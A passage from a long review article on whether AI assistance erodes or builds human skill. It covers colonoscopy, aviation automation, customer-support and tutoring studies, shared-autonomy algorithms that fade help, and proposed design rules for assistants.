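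The researchers' reply describes their study as a source of hypotheses, not definitive conclusions. A comparison with Polish centres that had no AI but went through the same suspension of screening would help separate the effect of the software from those of different patients and busier schedules.

#### Follow-up studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that looked for lasting effects after doctors stopped using the software. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often each doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

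| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the result does not rule out a moderate fall, from 28% to about 23%. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the final phase, so that group's result is less certain.

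The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone. A temporary loss would fit a change in effort better than a loss of knowledge. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, and may never have relied on it much. Finally, the Norwegian measure leaves out small polyps. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, so any loss there may have mainly affected growths that the Norwegian trial did not count.

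A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one because doctors worked both with and without the software during the same period. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, installed the software in half of a hospital's examination rooms and analysed 4,712 patients over three years. Detection in the other rooms did not decline. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over those three years, which could have hidden a loss caused by the software.

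*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI, where the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The patients in the two kinds of room may also have differed in ways that the researchers' matching missed. Either way, a steady adenoma detection rate doesn't guarantee that doctors are finding the most dangerous growths equally well.

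### Losing a skill and failing to learn it

To show that AI causes deskilling, researchers have to establish that people had a skill before they used AI and lost it because of that use. To show that AI prevents people from learning a skill in the first place, they need to compare beginners who learn with AI to beginners who learn without it.

Reports often confuse losing a skill with failing to learn one. Lenharo's article presents both the Polish study and Shen and Tamkin's experiment as evidence that AI erodes skills. But Shen and Tamkin tested programmers on a code library they had never used, so the programmers had no existing skill with it to lose.

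The same software may also affect experts and beginners differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six new doctors in Poland, three trained with AI and three without. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did without AI after training. Those trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others.

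The software may have taught the trainees what to look for. It marks a growth while the trainee is looking at that part of the bowel, so it can work as immediate feedback. The trainee still has to steer the camera and judge what the mark means. For an expert who already recognises adenomas, the marks add little information but may make careful searching seem less necessary.

However, each group had only three doctors, and they were not randomly assigned to their training. The large number of patients makes the estimate of each doctor's detection rate more precise, but the three who trained with AI may still have been more careful to begin with.

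Deskilling is easier to see when people have used automation for many years. Lenharo describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost access to the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system replaced mental work, although it did not use AI, and the accountants had much longer to forget their skills than the Polish doctors did.

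### Pilots and cockpit automation

Airline pilots provide the longest record of how automation affects experts. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, calculating and keeping track of where the aircraft was.

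Modern pilots fly often, but computers do much of the work. The autopilot moves the controls, and a *flight director* shows pilots which control movements to make when they fly by hand. A flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point to the next.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of this automation removed. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience. All had trained thoroughly in flying without the autopilot and flight director, but only two still practised it even sometimes. None practised navigating with the radio beacons that the computer had replaced.

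| Task without the usual automation | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during arrival | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Keeping the assigned speed during arrival | 7 of 48 attempts |
| Tuning a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon a landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Keeping the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |

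The pilots' physical control of the aircraft was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flight, and only one completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. They still knew how to operate the radio equipment, but most of the serious mistakes happened because they did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

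Faults in the instruments caused similar problems. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but five of the 16 did not compare the faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five strayed from their altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the warning that the wings were about to lose lift, and eight set it off at least four times.

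Casner and colleagues did not test the same pilots before they began using automation, or compare them with pilots who still navigated by hand, so some of these tasks may have been hard regardless of automation. For example, a fault that affects every airspeed reading would challenge any pilot. The pilots in the study who had practised dealing with confusing instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better, although that training may have covered only a few familiar faults.

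About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots who thought more often about things unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more low-speed warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by closely following what the computer does, and may lose them if they let their minds wander. But pilots who are easily distracted might make more mistakes even if they had lost no skill.

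Physical skills also fade eventually without practice. According to a paper published by the ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, Haslbeck and Hoermann found in 2016 that first officers on the long-haul Airbus A340 generally had more difficulty with manual flying than those on the A320, which mostly flies shorter routes. Long-haul crews make fewer landings, so they get less practice. It is therefore safer to conclude only that well-learned control skills fade more slowly than skills in navigation and diagnosis.

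#### What regulators ask of airlines

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects every airline pilot to be able to fly the whole route manually. Its rules require pilots to train for certain manual manoeuvres, including recovering from a loss of lift and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) adds advice on keeping up these skills in everyday work. The advice is not binding, and the FAA still lists it as active.

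According to this guidance, airlines should encourage pilots to fly manually on ordinary passenger flights, at least occasionally for an entire departure or arrival. Pilots should practise with different parts of the automation switched off, because each part does a different job. The captain decides when this is safe, based on factors such as weather, traffic and fatigue. Airlines should also test pilots with unexpected problems, because a pilot can pass a familiar exercise by rehearsing it.

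The FAA treats manual flying as both mental work and physical control, which fits what Casner and colleagues found. The agency advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports the number. So even in aviation, the regulator recommends regular unassisted practice without knowing exactly how much is enough.

### Customer-support workers during AI outages

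People can also keep some of their gains from an AI assistant when it stops working. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose company gave them an assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, and the agents could use, change or ignore them. With the assistant, agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained most.

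Occasional software outages provided an unplanned test of how agents performed without the assistant. Agents who had been using it still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned something from its suggestions, perhaps which questions to ask or how to explain a common solution.

This doesn't contradict the colonoscopy study. Many of the agents who benefited most were still learning their job, and the assistant showed them good replies to real problems many times a day, whereas the Polish doctors had decades of experience. The customer-support result is therefore better evidence that AI can teach beginners than that experts can rely on it without losing skill. Outages are also rare and brief, and handling chats faster doesn't necessarily mean handling them better.

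### What usage logs show and miss

AI companies have records of millions of conversations, far more data than any of these studies. But the records mostly show what people do with AI, not what they can do without it. Applying Fan's framework to the colonoscopy software makes the gap clear:

| Quantity | Example from colonoscopy | What a usage log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Help offered (*Z*) | Marks on the screen | Usually the version of the tool and its settings |
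| Thinking the person does (*A*) | How carefully the doctor searches | Indirect signs, such as the wording of requests |
| Immediate output (*Y*) | Adenomas found with AI | Often the output, but not always its quality |
| Change in unassisted ability (Δ*K*) | Change in the detection rate without AI | Nothing, unless someone adds a test |

A log from the Polish centres' software would have covered only examinations with AI, in which doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. It would not have shown that their detection rate without AI had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%.

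Fan cites data from more than four million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, in which people worked with the AI in about 57% of use and handed a task over to it in 43%. In a separate set of 574,740 student conversations, students gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement about 47% of the time. They handed over creating and analysing far more often than simpler kinds of work.

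These figures don't show whether the students learned less. One student may submit an AI-written essay unread while another spends an hour finding its mistakes, and if the checking happens outside the chat, their conversations look identical. A log may not show the person's purpose either.

Logs also record some people's work more than others'. Fan compared 670 US occupations and found that AI use averaged 12–13% in those that usually require at least a bachelor's degree, and less than 1% in those that require little preparation. If most users are already skilled, rising output could hide a failure to learn among beginners. But the comparison covers occupations, not individuals, so it doesn't show which users are still learning.

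Automatic labels can add further errors. In a pilot analysis, Fan tried to classify the thinking involved in work tasks using only the main verb in their descriptions. Two people who read the full descriptions agreed with each other at 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, but the verb method agreed with people at only 0.49. Researchers who want to infer a person's share of the thinking from conversations would need to check their labels in the same way.

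Adding test scores to the logs helps only if the tests are comparable. Fan examined records linking 181 university students' AI conversations to their grades. The students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than in supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't measure how much the students depended on AI.

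### Two platforms that link use to later performance

Some online platforms test their users regularly, so researchers can compare changes in practice with later test results. Fan describes two 2026 studies of such platforms.

Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform that adapts to each student. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores on later retention tests fell when someone supervised the test and rose when nobody did. Anyone looking only at the unsupervised scores might have concluded that students were learning more. The opposite trends suggest that some students were using AI both to practise and to take tests.

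However, the release of ChatGPT affected everyone at about the same time, and the researchers did not randomly assign who could use it, so other changes in teaching or in the students could have contributed to the fall. The study is stronger evidence that unsupervised scores have become a poor measure of learning than it is of how much learning AI prevented.

Yao used submission records and contest ratings to study people who practise for programming contests. Signs of reliance on AI during practice predicted smaller gains in skill among people who seemed to use it in place of their own work, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside their own work.

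This matches the pattern in the experiments and has the same weakness. People chose how to use AI, and those already losing interest in improving may have been more likely to let it do the work. Yao also had to infer AI use from patterns in the submissions. A contest rating measures unassisted skill only if people don't use AI during the contest.

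## Algorithms that weigh present results against later skill

In most of the experiments described so far, a designer set the rules for giving help in advance. An algorithm can instead choose the help moment by moment, but its designer first has to specify a goal. The cost function for Emken's treadmill controller penalized large errors and large forces, but had no term for how well the person would step once the robot was gone.

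Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, set two goals. They describe a person's skill as a *policy*, a rule that turns each situation into an action. Results should be good while the assistant is helping, and the person's policy should improve, so that results are also good when the person works alone. A simple way to combine these goals is a weighted score:

score = (1 − *w*) × assisted result + *w* × later unassisted result

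Only the present job counts when *w* is zero, and only the person's later ability counts when it is one. Someone has to choose this weight, as with the treadmill controller's λ.

An algorithm has to choose what help to give minutes or months before anyone can see how well the person performs without it. Designers therefore need a predictor of later skill that a computer can calculate in time, and their algorithms differ mainly in which predictor they use.

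### Looking further ahead

One approach is to give future results more weight. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor who estimates a patient's risk of infection from tests that an algorithm selects. The doctor interprets the results and learns how much a test matters only by using it.

In their example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes the weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. The doctor therefore badly overrates the most informative test. Each test the doctor uses adds the square of the doctor's error about its weight to the expected loss. Each omitted test adds the square of its true weight. For the first patient, the losses are:

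all three tests: 0.5² + 0² + 0.05² = 0.2525

without the most informative test: 0.3² + 0² + 0.05² = 0.0925

Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. From the second patient onwards, the loss is zero with all three tests and 0.09 without the most informative one. Teaching the doctor adds 0.16 to the loss on the first patient and reduces it by 0.09 on each later patient, so the total loss is lower from the third patient onwards.

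Noti and colleagues represent patience with a number δ between zero and one, and give each patient δ times the weight of the one before. Teaching is worthwhile if the discounted savings, 0.09 × δ / (1 − δ), exceed 0.16, which requires δ above 0.64. An algorithm that halved the weight of each successive result (δ = 0.5), as the pen-tracing controller AR3n did, would never introduce the best test.

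But giving more weight to later results doesn't by itself make an algorithm preserve unassisted skill. In this model, the algorithm always selects the doctor's tests, so the doctor's learning counts only because it improves later assisted decisions. If an AI made accurate diagnoses by itself and was always available, teaching the doctor wouldn't raise the algorithm's score, even if later results counted heavily. An algorithm meant to preserve unassisted skill therefore needs a separate term for that skill in its score.

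People's own choices can make the problem worse. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which skill grows when people practise and learn from errors, and decays when they delegate. People delegate more when assisted work seems to go better than their own. Small differences in initial skill can therefore lead to very different outcomes, and some people end up performing worse than they would have without AI. A more capable AI can increase this risk because delegation looks beneficial for longer while skill declines. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate how many people it affects.

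### Why blending doesn't teach

The standard form of shared autonomy is *blending*, which combines the two inputs in fixed proportions:

executed action = α × machine's action + (1 − α) × person's action

The assistance level α ranges from zero, where the person has full control, to one, where the machine does. Suppose a bend requires turning the wheel 30 degrees, but a novice driver turns it only 10. With α at 0.8, the car responds as if the driver had turned the wheel 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 degrees, and it follows the bend fairly well.

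Srivastava and colleagues give misplaced credit as a reason why useful assistance may fail to teach. The novice turned the wheel 10 degrees with assistance and got a good result, so would naturally conclude that 10 degrees was about right. When the novice drives alone, the same turn will send the car wide. Unlike slacking, which reduces how much people practise, misplaced credit can lead them to practise the wrong action. The robot that cancelled wrong pushes in the pendulum experiment largely avoided this problem, because people could feel that a rejected push had done nothing.

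### Overriding only costly mistakes

An assistant can also let people see the results of their own actions by leaving small mistakes uncorrected. Bragg and Brunskill first presented an early algorithm of this kind in 2019 and described it in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2020). They argued that assistance should often support learning or skill maintenance as well as performance.

Their rule uses a *Q-value*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). This is the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. As Srivastava and colleagues describe the rule, the assistant calculates how much the person's action would cost compared with an expert's:

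Δ*Q* = *Q*(*s*, expert's action) − *Q*(*s*, person's action)

If this gap is below a threshold, the person's action goes ahead. Above it, the assistant may substitute the expert's action, with a probability that rises in proportion to the gap. Suppose the threshold is 10 points. Drifting slightly wide might produce a gap of 3 points, so the driver sees the car drift and can learn from it. Steering towards a wall might produce a gap of 60, so the assistant will probably step in.

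The rule requires reliable Q-values, so a computer must already be able to judge nearly every action in the task. The rule also assumes that people learn by *Q-learning*. A Q-learner estimates how good each action is in each situation. After acting, it moves its estimate for that action towards the reward it received plus the best future reward it now expects.

People may learn partly this way, but they also follow instructions, reason about causes and forget. A standard Q-learner doesn't try less hard because help is available, so simulating a person with one would not reveal slacking. Bragg and Brunskill tested their algorithm on several tasks, including flight control, but the users were simulated.

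### Proximal State Nudging

Srivastava and colleagues wanted a method that did not need a detailed model of how people learn. They drew on psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. In Proximal State Nudging, the assistant guides a person towards situations in this zone and then reduces its help there.

#### Estimating learnability

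The algorithm first estimates the *learnability* of each situation, or state, *s*:

learnability of *s* = expected reward from *s* with help − expected reward from *s* without help

Learnability is low when a driver can already handle a straight road, because help adds little. It is also low when the car is spinning so badly that the driver will crash even with help. It is high when help turns a likely failure into a success. The researchers use recordings of people working with and without assistance to estimate the expected reward in each case, then rescale the difference to a number φ between zero and one.

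This gives designers a way to estimate the right difficulty in advance, which the challenge point framework lacked. But the gap measures where help improves performance, and people may not learn most there. A strong enough assistant can succeed in situations far beyond the learner's ability, and the gap will then make those situations look highly learnable.

#### Choosing a path and reducing help

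The assistant compares several possible paths over the next few moments. Each path τ gets a score:

*J*(τ) = *w*₁ × average φ along the path + *w*₂ × task reward

Srivastava and colleagues set both weights to 0.5. The assistant takes the first step of the highest-scoring path and then plans again. It also lowers its share of control where learnability is high:

α′ = α × (1 − φ)

Suppose the novice driver approaches a bend where φ is 0.75, and the normal assistance level is 0.8. The assistance falls to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The planner considers a tight path with an average learnability of 0.2 and a task reward of 0.9, and a wider path with 0.7 for both:

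tight path: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

wide path: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.70

The assistant chooses the wide path, although the tight one would give better immediate performance. If the wide path requires a 25-degree turn and the novice turns the wheel 10 degrees, the car responds as if the turn were 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10 = 13 degrees. With the usual help, the turn would have been 22 degrees. The novice's mistake now has a visible effect on the car.

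Under this rule, help changes with the situation. A robot's forgetting factor reduces help as time passes without errors, but this rule reduces help over a whole course of training only if someone keeps updating the estimates as the person improves.

The researchers first tested the method on simulated learners in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft. These learners used a form of Q-learning, so the test met one of the main assumptions of Bragg and Brunskill's rule. After 300 attempts, learners trained with Proximal State Nudging landed unaided more often than those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's rule, with blending, or with no help. When assisted, they did about as well as those trained with Bragg and Brunskill's rule.

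### Tests with human drivers

Srivastava and colleagues then tested 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Thirty drove around a racetrack and 30 practised parallel parking. In each group of 30, ten people practised with Proximal State Nudging, ten with blending at α = 0.8, and ten without help.

The racing group drove two laps alone, two practice laps under their assigned condition, and two more alone. The parking group made two attempts alone and four practice attempts, then two attempts alone from a familiar starting angle and two from a new one. Everything took place in one session of about an hour.

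On the racetrack, Proximal State Nudging improved unassisted lap times about five times as much as blending did. But people who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than those trained with Proximal State Nudging. Proximal State Nudging did better than practising alone on two other measures, smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving. The researchers suggest that people practising alone concentrated on speed and neglected other aspects of good driving. Those who practised alone also had about twice as many collisions during practice as those with either kind of help.

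In the parking task, the clearest difference appeared when people started from a new angle: those trained with Proximal State Nudging improved more than seven times as much as those trained with blending. This was a limited test of transfer, because people still parked in the same space. The advantages of Proximal State Nudging at the familiar angle were less certain. During practice, it led to fewer collisions than no help, but blending was even safer.

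Ratios such as five and seven can exaggerate the benefit because people who practised with blending improved so little. If one group cuts its lap time by one second and another by five, the second gain is five times as large but may still be modest. With only ten people in each group, the size of the difference is also uncertain.

The experiments also left parts of the method untested. The researchers estimated learnability beforehand from other novice drivers and kept the estimates fixed during the session. A driver's speed and position affected the help, but the assistant did not learn what each driver found difficult. In the parking task, the researchers gave every candidate path the same task reward, so the planner chose the starting position with the highest learnability without weighing it against immediate performance. That may be one reason blending was safer.

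The paper's subtitle refers to skill atrophy, but the experiments measured how much people improved in one session. They did not examine whether blending erodes skilled drivers' ability over time or whether Proximal State Nudging preserves it. A delayed test would show whether the gains last, and a study of experienced drivers could test for deskilling.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers chose which skill the student should practise instead of which path to take. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) compared each student's driving with and without help and identified the skills, such as braking softly, that help improved most. The assistant then made the student practise one of those skills. In a study of 50 people, this coaching improved driving time and smoothness more than practising alone. The method was more personal than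 the later experiments because it measured each student's response to help.

### Choosing the kind of advice

Help with a decision is harder to adjust than help with steering, because there is no obvious way to give someone 20% of an answer. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that chose between four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

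People chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person, such as someone who wanted to become more flexible. In the first stage, 142 people received randomly chosen kinds of help and also answered test questions alone. The program learned from these records through *offline reinforcement learning*, so it did not have to experiment on new users while learning.

The researchers scored each choice of help using

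*r* = (1 − λ) × *p* + λ × *d*

Here *p* and *d* are each one or zero: *p* is one if the person answered the current question correctly, and *d* is one if they later answered a question on the same topic correctly without help. This is the weighted score from the start of this section, and it uses earlier participants' test results to predict later skill.

The program distinguished 64 situations, based on the topic, whether the AI was right, the person's previous answers and how much the person enjoyed effortful thinking. The researchers produced one set of choices for immediate accuracy alone (λ = 0) and another for learning alone (λ = 1). They tested these on 316 people in one experiment and 964 in another. Each session ended with questions that people answered without assistance.

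In both experiments, people using the program designed for accuracy answered more questions correctly than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. But the researchers had given the program data showing when the AI's recommendation was wrong, which a real assistant would usually lack. The program often gave no help in those cases.

The program that aimed for learning was less successful. People using it did not do significantly better on the final test in either experiment than people who always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the first experiment, only people less inclined towards effortful thinking learned more from it than from the accuracy program, and that advantage did not appear in the larger experiment.

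The program had little data to learn from. The 142 people gave about 3,400 answers during practice, or only about 13 for each combination of situation and kind of help. A single later question determined whether the program counted a person as having learned. Buçinca and colleagues also suspect that none of the four kinds of help taught reliably, in which case even choosing perfectly among them would achieve little.

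The fixed rule of always giving an explanation without a recommendation showed some promise. In the larger experiment, people less inclined towards effortful thinking learned more under this rule than when they were given both. This agrees with Gajos and Mamykina's earlier result on food choices. But these people also followed the AI's misleading explanations more often, so the rule made their immediate decisions less reliable.

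### Choosing when to allow AI

In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) trained a program to decide when students could use an ordinary chatbot while they read about social media and answered questions. Its decisions were based on the student's time on the task, number of failed attempts and use of AI on earlier tasks.

The program's score rewarded finishing the task, getting access to AI after a struggle, and alternating between work with and without AI. It penalised slow work and early access. The researchers based the score on theories of learning, not on measurements of what students remembered. They trained the program on simulated students, whose characteristics they had estimated from a pilot study with nine people.

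In the experiment, 105 university students worked under one of three conditions, did a group drawing exercise to distract them, and then took a test without AI:

| Access to the chatbot | Average requests | Unassisted score out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 11.25 | 4.03 |
| When the program allowed it | 2.46 | 5.11 |
| Never | 0 | 5.25 |

Timed access was significantly better than constant access, by 0.59 standard deviations, but no better than a complete ban. About 43% of the students with timed access never used the chatbot, either because the program did not allow it or because they chose not to. The benefit may therefore have come from using AI less rather than from using it at well-chosen moments. A comparison with students who got the same amount of access at random times would test this.

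Rotter and colleagues also assigned everyone in a session to the same condition. There were only nine sessions, about three per condition, so differences between sessions could have affected the scores. They strongly encouraged students to use AI whenever it was available, which may have made constant access more harmful than it would normally be.

Another option is to keep the help the same and change the task. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a program chose the difficulty of each student's next problem. These students did better than those given a fixed sequence of increasingly hard problems. But they also received somewhat harder problems on average, so the trial alone can't show whether they benefited from the personalised choices or just from the extra difficulty.

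### Leaving decisions to the user

Some assistants that limit their help have not yet been tested for their effect on unassisted skill. One is the coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), which was trained to write the predictable parts of a program and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make. Its training was based on *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's next action affects what happens afterwards. Choosing a method for solving the problem, for example, affects the program much more than typing the standard ending of a line.

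A language model estimates where the choices are by calculating how likely each possible continuation is. The researchers train the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a limit. Suppose the limit is 1/16, or about 0.06, and the next three pieces of code have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. The first two together have a probability of 0.72. Adding the third lowers it to 0.036, which is below the limit, so the assistant learns to stop after two pieces and let the programmer decide what comes next.

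Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one whose suggestions had a length limit. Fourteen said they preferred the new assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the ordinary one, and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1% compared with 6.2%). They also deleted less of the code they had accepted.

These results show that people may prefer an assistant that does less, unlike the users in Buçinca's 2021 experiment, who disliked the restrictions that helped them most. But the participants did not write another program alone afterwards, so the study does not show whether they kept or improved their skills. Empowerment doesn't measure skill, because someone with a powerful assistant can have great influence over a program without being able to write it alone. The method might preserve practice at making decisions while the programmer gradually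 forgets how to write the routine code that the assistant supplies.

### Tutors that fade their help

General-purpose chatbots usually give extensive help. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that over 95% of one assistant's replies to students explained the material or solved the problem, and that hints were rare. The amount of support in the replies did not consistently predict students' scores on exams taken without AI. But because nearly all the replies gave a lot of help, the study provides little evidence about the effect of giving less.

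*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes CoMeT, a programming tutor that increases and reduces its help during a conversation. CoMeT divides a task into decisions, such as whether a program should apply a surcharge before or after a discount. For each decision, it has four levels of help. It starts by asking a question and pointing to where the answer can be found, then adds a specific hint, then offers a contrasting example, and finally makes the decision for the learner.

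The rule for moving between these levels is simple:

- If the learner resolves the difficulty, the next level is 1.
- If the tutor gave help and the learner did not resolve the difficulty, the next level is one higher.
- Otherwise, the level stays the same.

A robot with a forgetting factor withdraws its force gradually, whereas CoMeT returns to its lightest help after one success. CoMeT also has to judge success from what a learner writes, which may not answer its question. Hou and colleagues found that the tutor's reductions in help tended to last when the learner's message addressed the decision at hand, even if it was not very thorough.

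A possible weakness of the rule is that a learner who makes no effort receives more help, just as a patient who stopped trying got more from the Lokomat controller that stiffened when effort fell. A determined learner could keep asking until the tutor gives in.

CoMeT seems to have rarely given away the full answer in the experiment, in which 131 adults each did three Python tasks with three different tutors. It did so in about one session in 16, compared with about one in six for a tutor designed to ask questions and never give the answer. People found CoMeT less frustrating than the question-only tutor, and had to make about as many decisions for themselves with either.

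Hou and colleagues set out to measure the demands on learners, what they delegated and how frustrated they became, but not what they could later program alone. To test that later skill, researchers could assign each person to one tutor for several sessions and ask everyone to write a new program without help a week later. One group should use a version of CoMeT that increases its help but never fades it. If that group did worse than the group with the full version, fading would explain the difference.

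## Design rules for AI assistants and the limits of the comparison

A designer who wanted an AI assistant to preserve its users' skills could copy the therapy robots by having the assistant give the least help that works, then withdraw it. Whether that makes sense depends on how closely thinking with an assistant resembles moving an arm with a robot.

### Matching the parts

| Part | Therapy robot | AI assistant |
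|---|---|---|
| Error | Distance between the limb and the correct path | Wrong or missing steps in the person's work |
| Effort | Force from the patient's muscles | Planning, producing and checking that the person does |
| Assistance | Force from the robot | Anything from a hint to a finished answer |
| Fading | Less force at each attempt | Smaller hints, or a longer wait before help |

The comparison between rehabilitation robots and AI assistants works best for error when software can check the work, as when a program either passes its tests or fails them. It works less well for effort, because a student's thinking and an assistant's hint don't add up to any known total. If a lift takes 20 newtons and the robot supplies 5, the patient supplies the other 15, but nobody can calculate what share of an algebra problem the student did.

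A robot's force ends when the motor stops, but people can remember an AI assistant's explanation and use it the next day. The customer-support agents in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's 2025 study apparently did this during outages of their AI tool. If a designer tried to minimise explanations along with other kinds of help, the assistant would teach less.

### Where the comparison fails

A robot measures the position of a limb many times a second, so it can respond to an error within the same movement. Errors in reasoning often go unmeasured. A sales report that leaves out refunds still shows a plausible total, so the mistake doesn't prompt the person who wrote it to try harder. The same is true when a doctor misses a growth. An assistant that can't detect the mistake either will withdraw its help too early, because it will assume that the person is skilled when it sees no errors.

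Rehabilitation patients slack automatically, but people using an AI assistant can also delegate a task on purpose. Fading the assistance counters a decline in effort that the person didn't choose. If someone has decided that a task isn't worth learning, fading only makes the product worse for them, and a reason to learn the task would probably help more than a more sophisticated controller.

Users' goals also differ. Patients in therapy generally want to regain their movement, which is what the robot's designer wants too, but many people who use an AI assistant want only the result.

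People who use AI assistants can also get help elsewhere. A patient strapped into a robot can't turn to another machine, but a student whose tutor withholds an answer can paste the question into a different chatbot. In Shen and Tamkin's 2026 pilot, some people in the group meant to work without AI used it anyway. Restrictions will therefore work best where the person has agreed to them or someone is supervising, as in a classroom.

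Finally, mental skills take longer to build. Emken and colleagues could estimate in a single session how fast a walker's effort fell, but learning to program or to read an X-ray takes months. A monthly test of unassisted skill gives only 12 measurements a year, fewer than a treadmill provides in the first minute. The assistant will probably also change within that year.

### Eight rules and their support

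Even with these differences, the evidence suggests some rules. The table shows where each one comes from.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Ask which skills the person wants to keep | Conjecture |
| Let the person attempt first | Conjecture; trials with AI are mixed |
| Give the smallest useful hint | Trials with AI, for withholding full answers |
| Withdraw help faster than effort falls | Carried over from movement research |
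| Tolerate small errors | Carried over from movement research |
| Step in fully where errors are dangerous | Carried over from movement research, with one driving study |
| Test unassisted ability at intervals | Trials with AI show the need; the effect on skill is conjecture |
| Give beginners more help | Carried over from movement research; evidence on AI is mixed |

#### Ask which skills the person wants to keep

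A request often doesn't show whether the user wants to learn how to do the task, so the assistant has to ask. It could ask once, at the start of a project, and store the answer. An analyst might say they want to learn database queries but not chart formatting. The evidence for asking is indirect. In Poulidis and colleagues' 2025 chess trial, for example, a help button did less harm to more motivated players, which suggests that what people want from practice matters.

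People may say they want to learn because it sounds good, and then resent the hints. They may also not know which skills they will miss. An assistant should therefore treat their stated preference as a setting they can change.

#### Let the person attempt first

A first attempt guarantees at least a little practice. It also shows the assistant what the person can already do, as the waiting period does in some therapy robots. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 puzzle experiment, people who worked alone for longer before asking for help improved more, although they chose how long to wait.

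Trying first does not always help people learn. Gajos and Mamykina found in 2022 that people who chose a meal before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation showed no detectable learning. A student can also type a random number to unlock the hint, much as a patient can give one push and let the robot do the rest. So people are more likely to learn from an attempt if the assistant responds by pointing out the step that went wrong instead of replacing the whole solution. Someone who has no idea how to begin should see an example first.

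#### Give the smallest useful hint

The best evidence is a 2024 trial by Bastani and colleagues in Turkish classrooms, in which only the pupils who could get full answers did worse on the exam. The trial supports withholding the full answer, but it doesn't show that the smallest hint is best.

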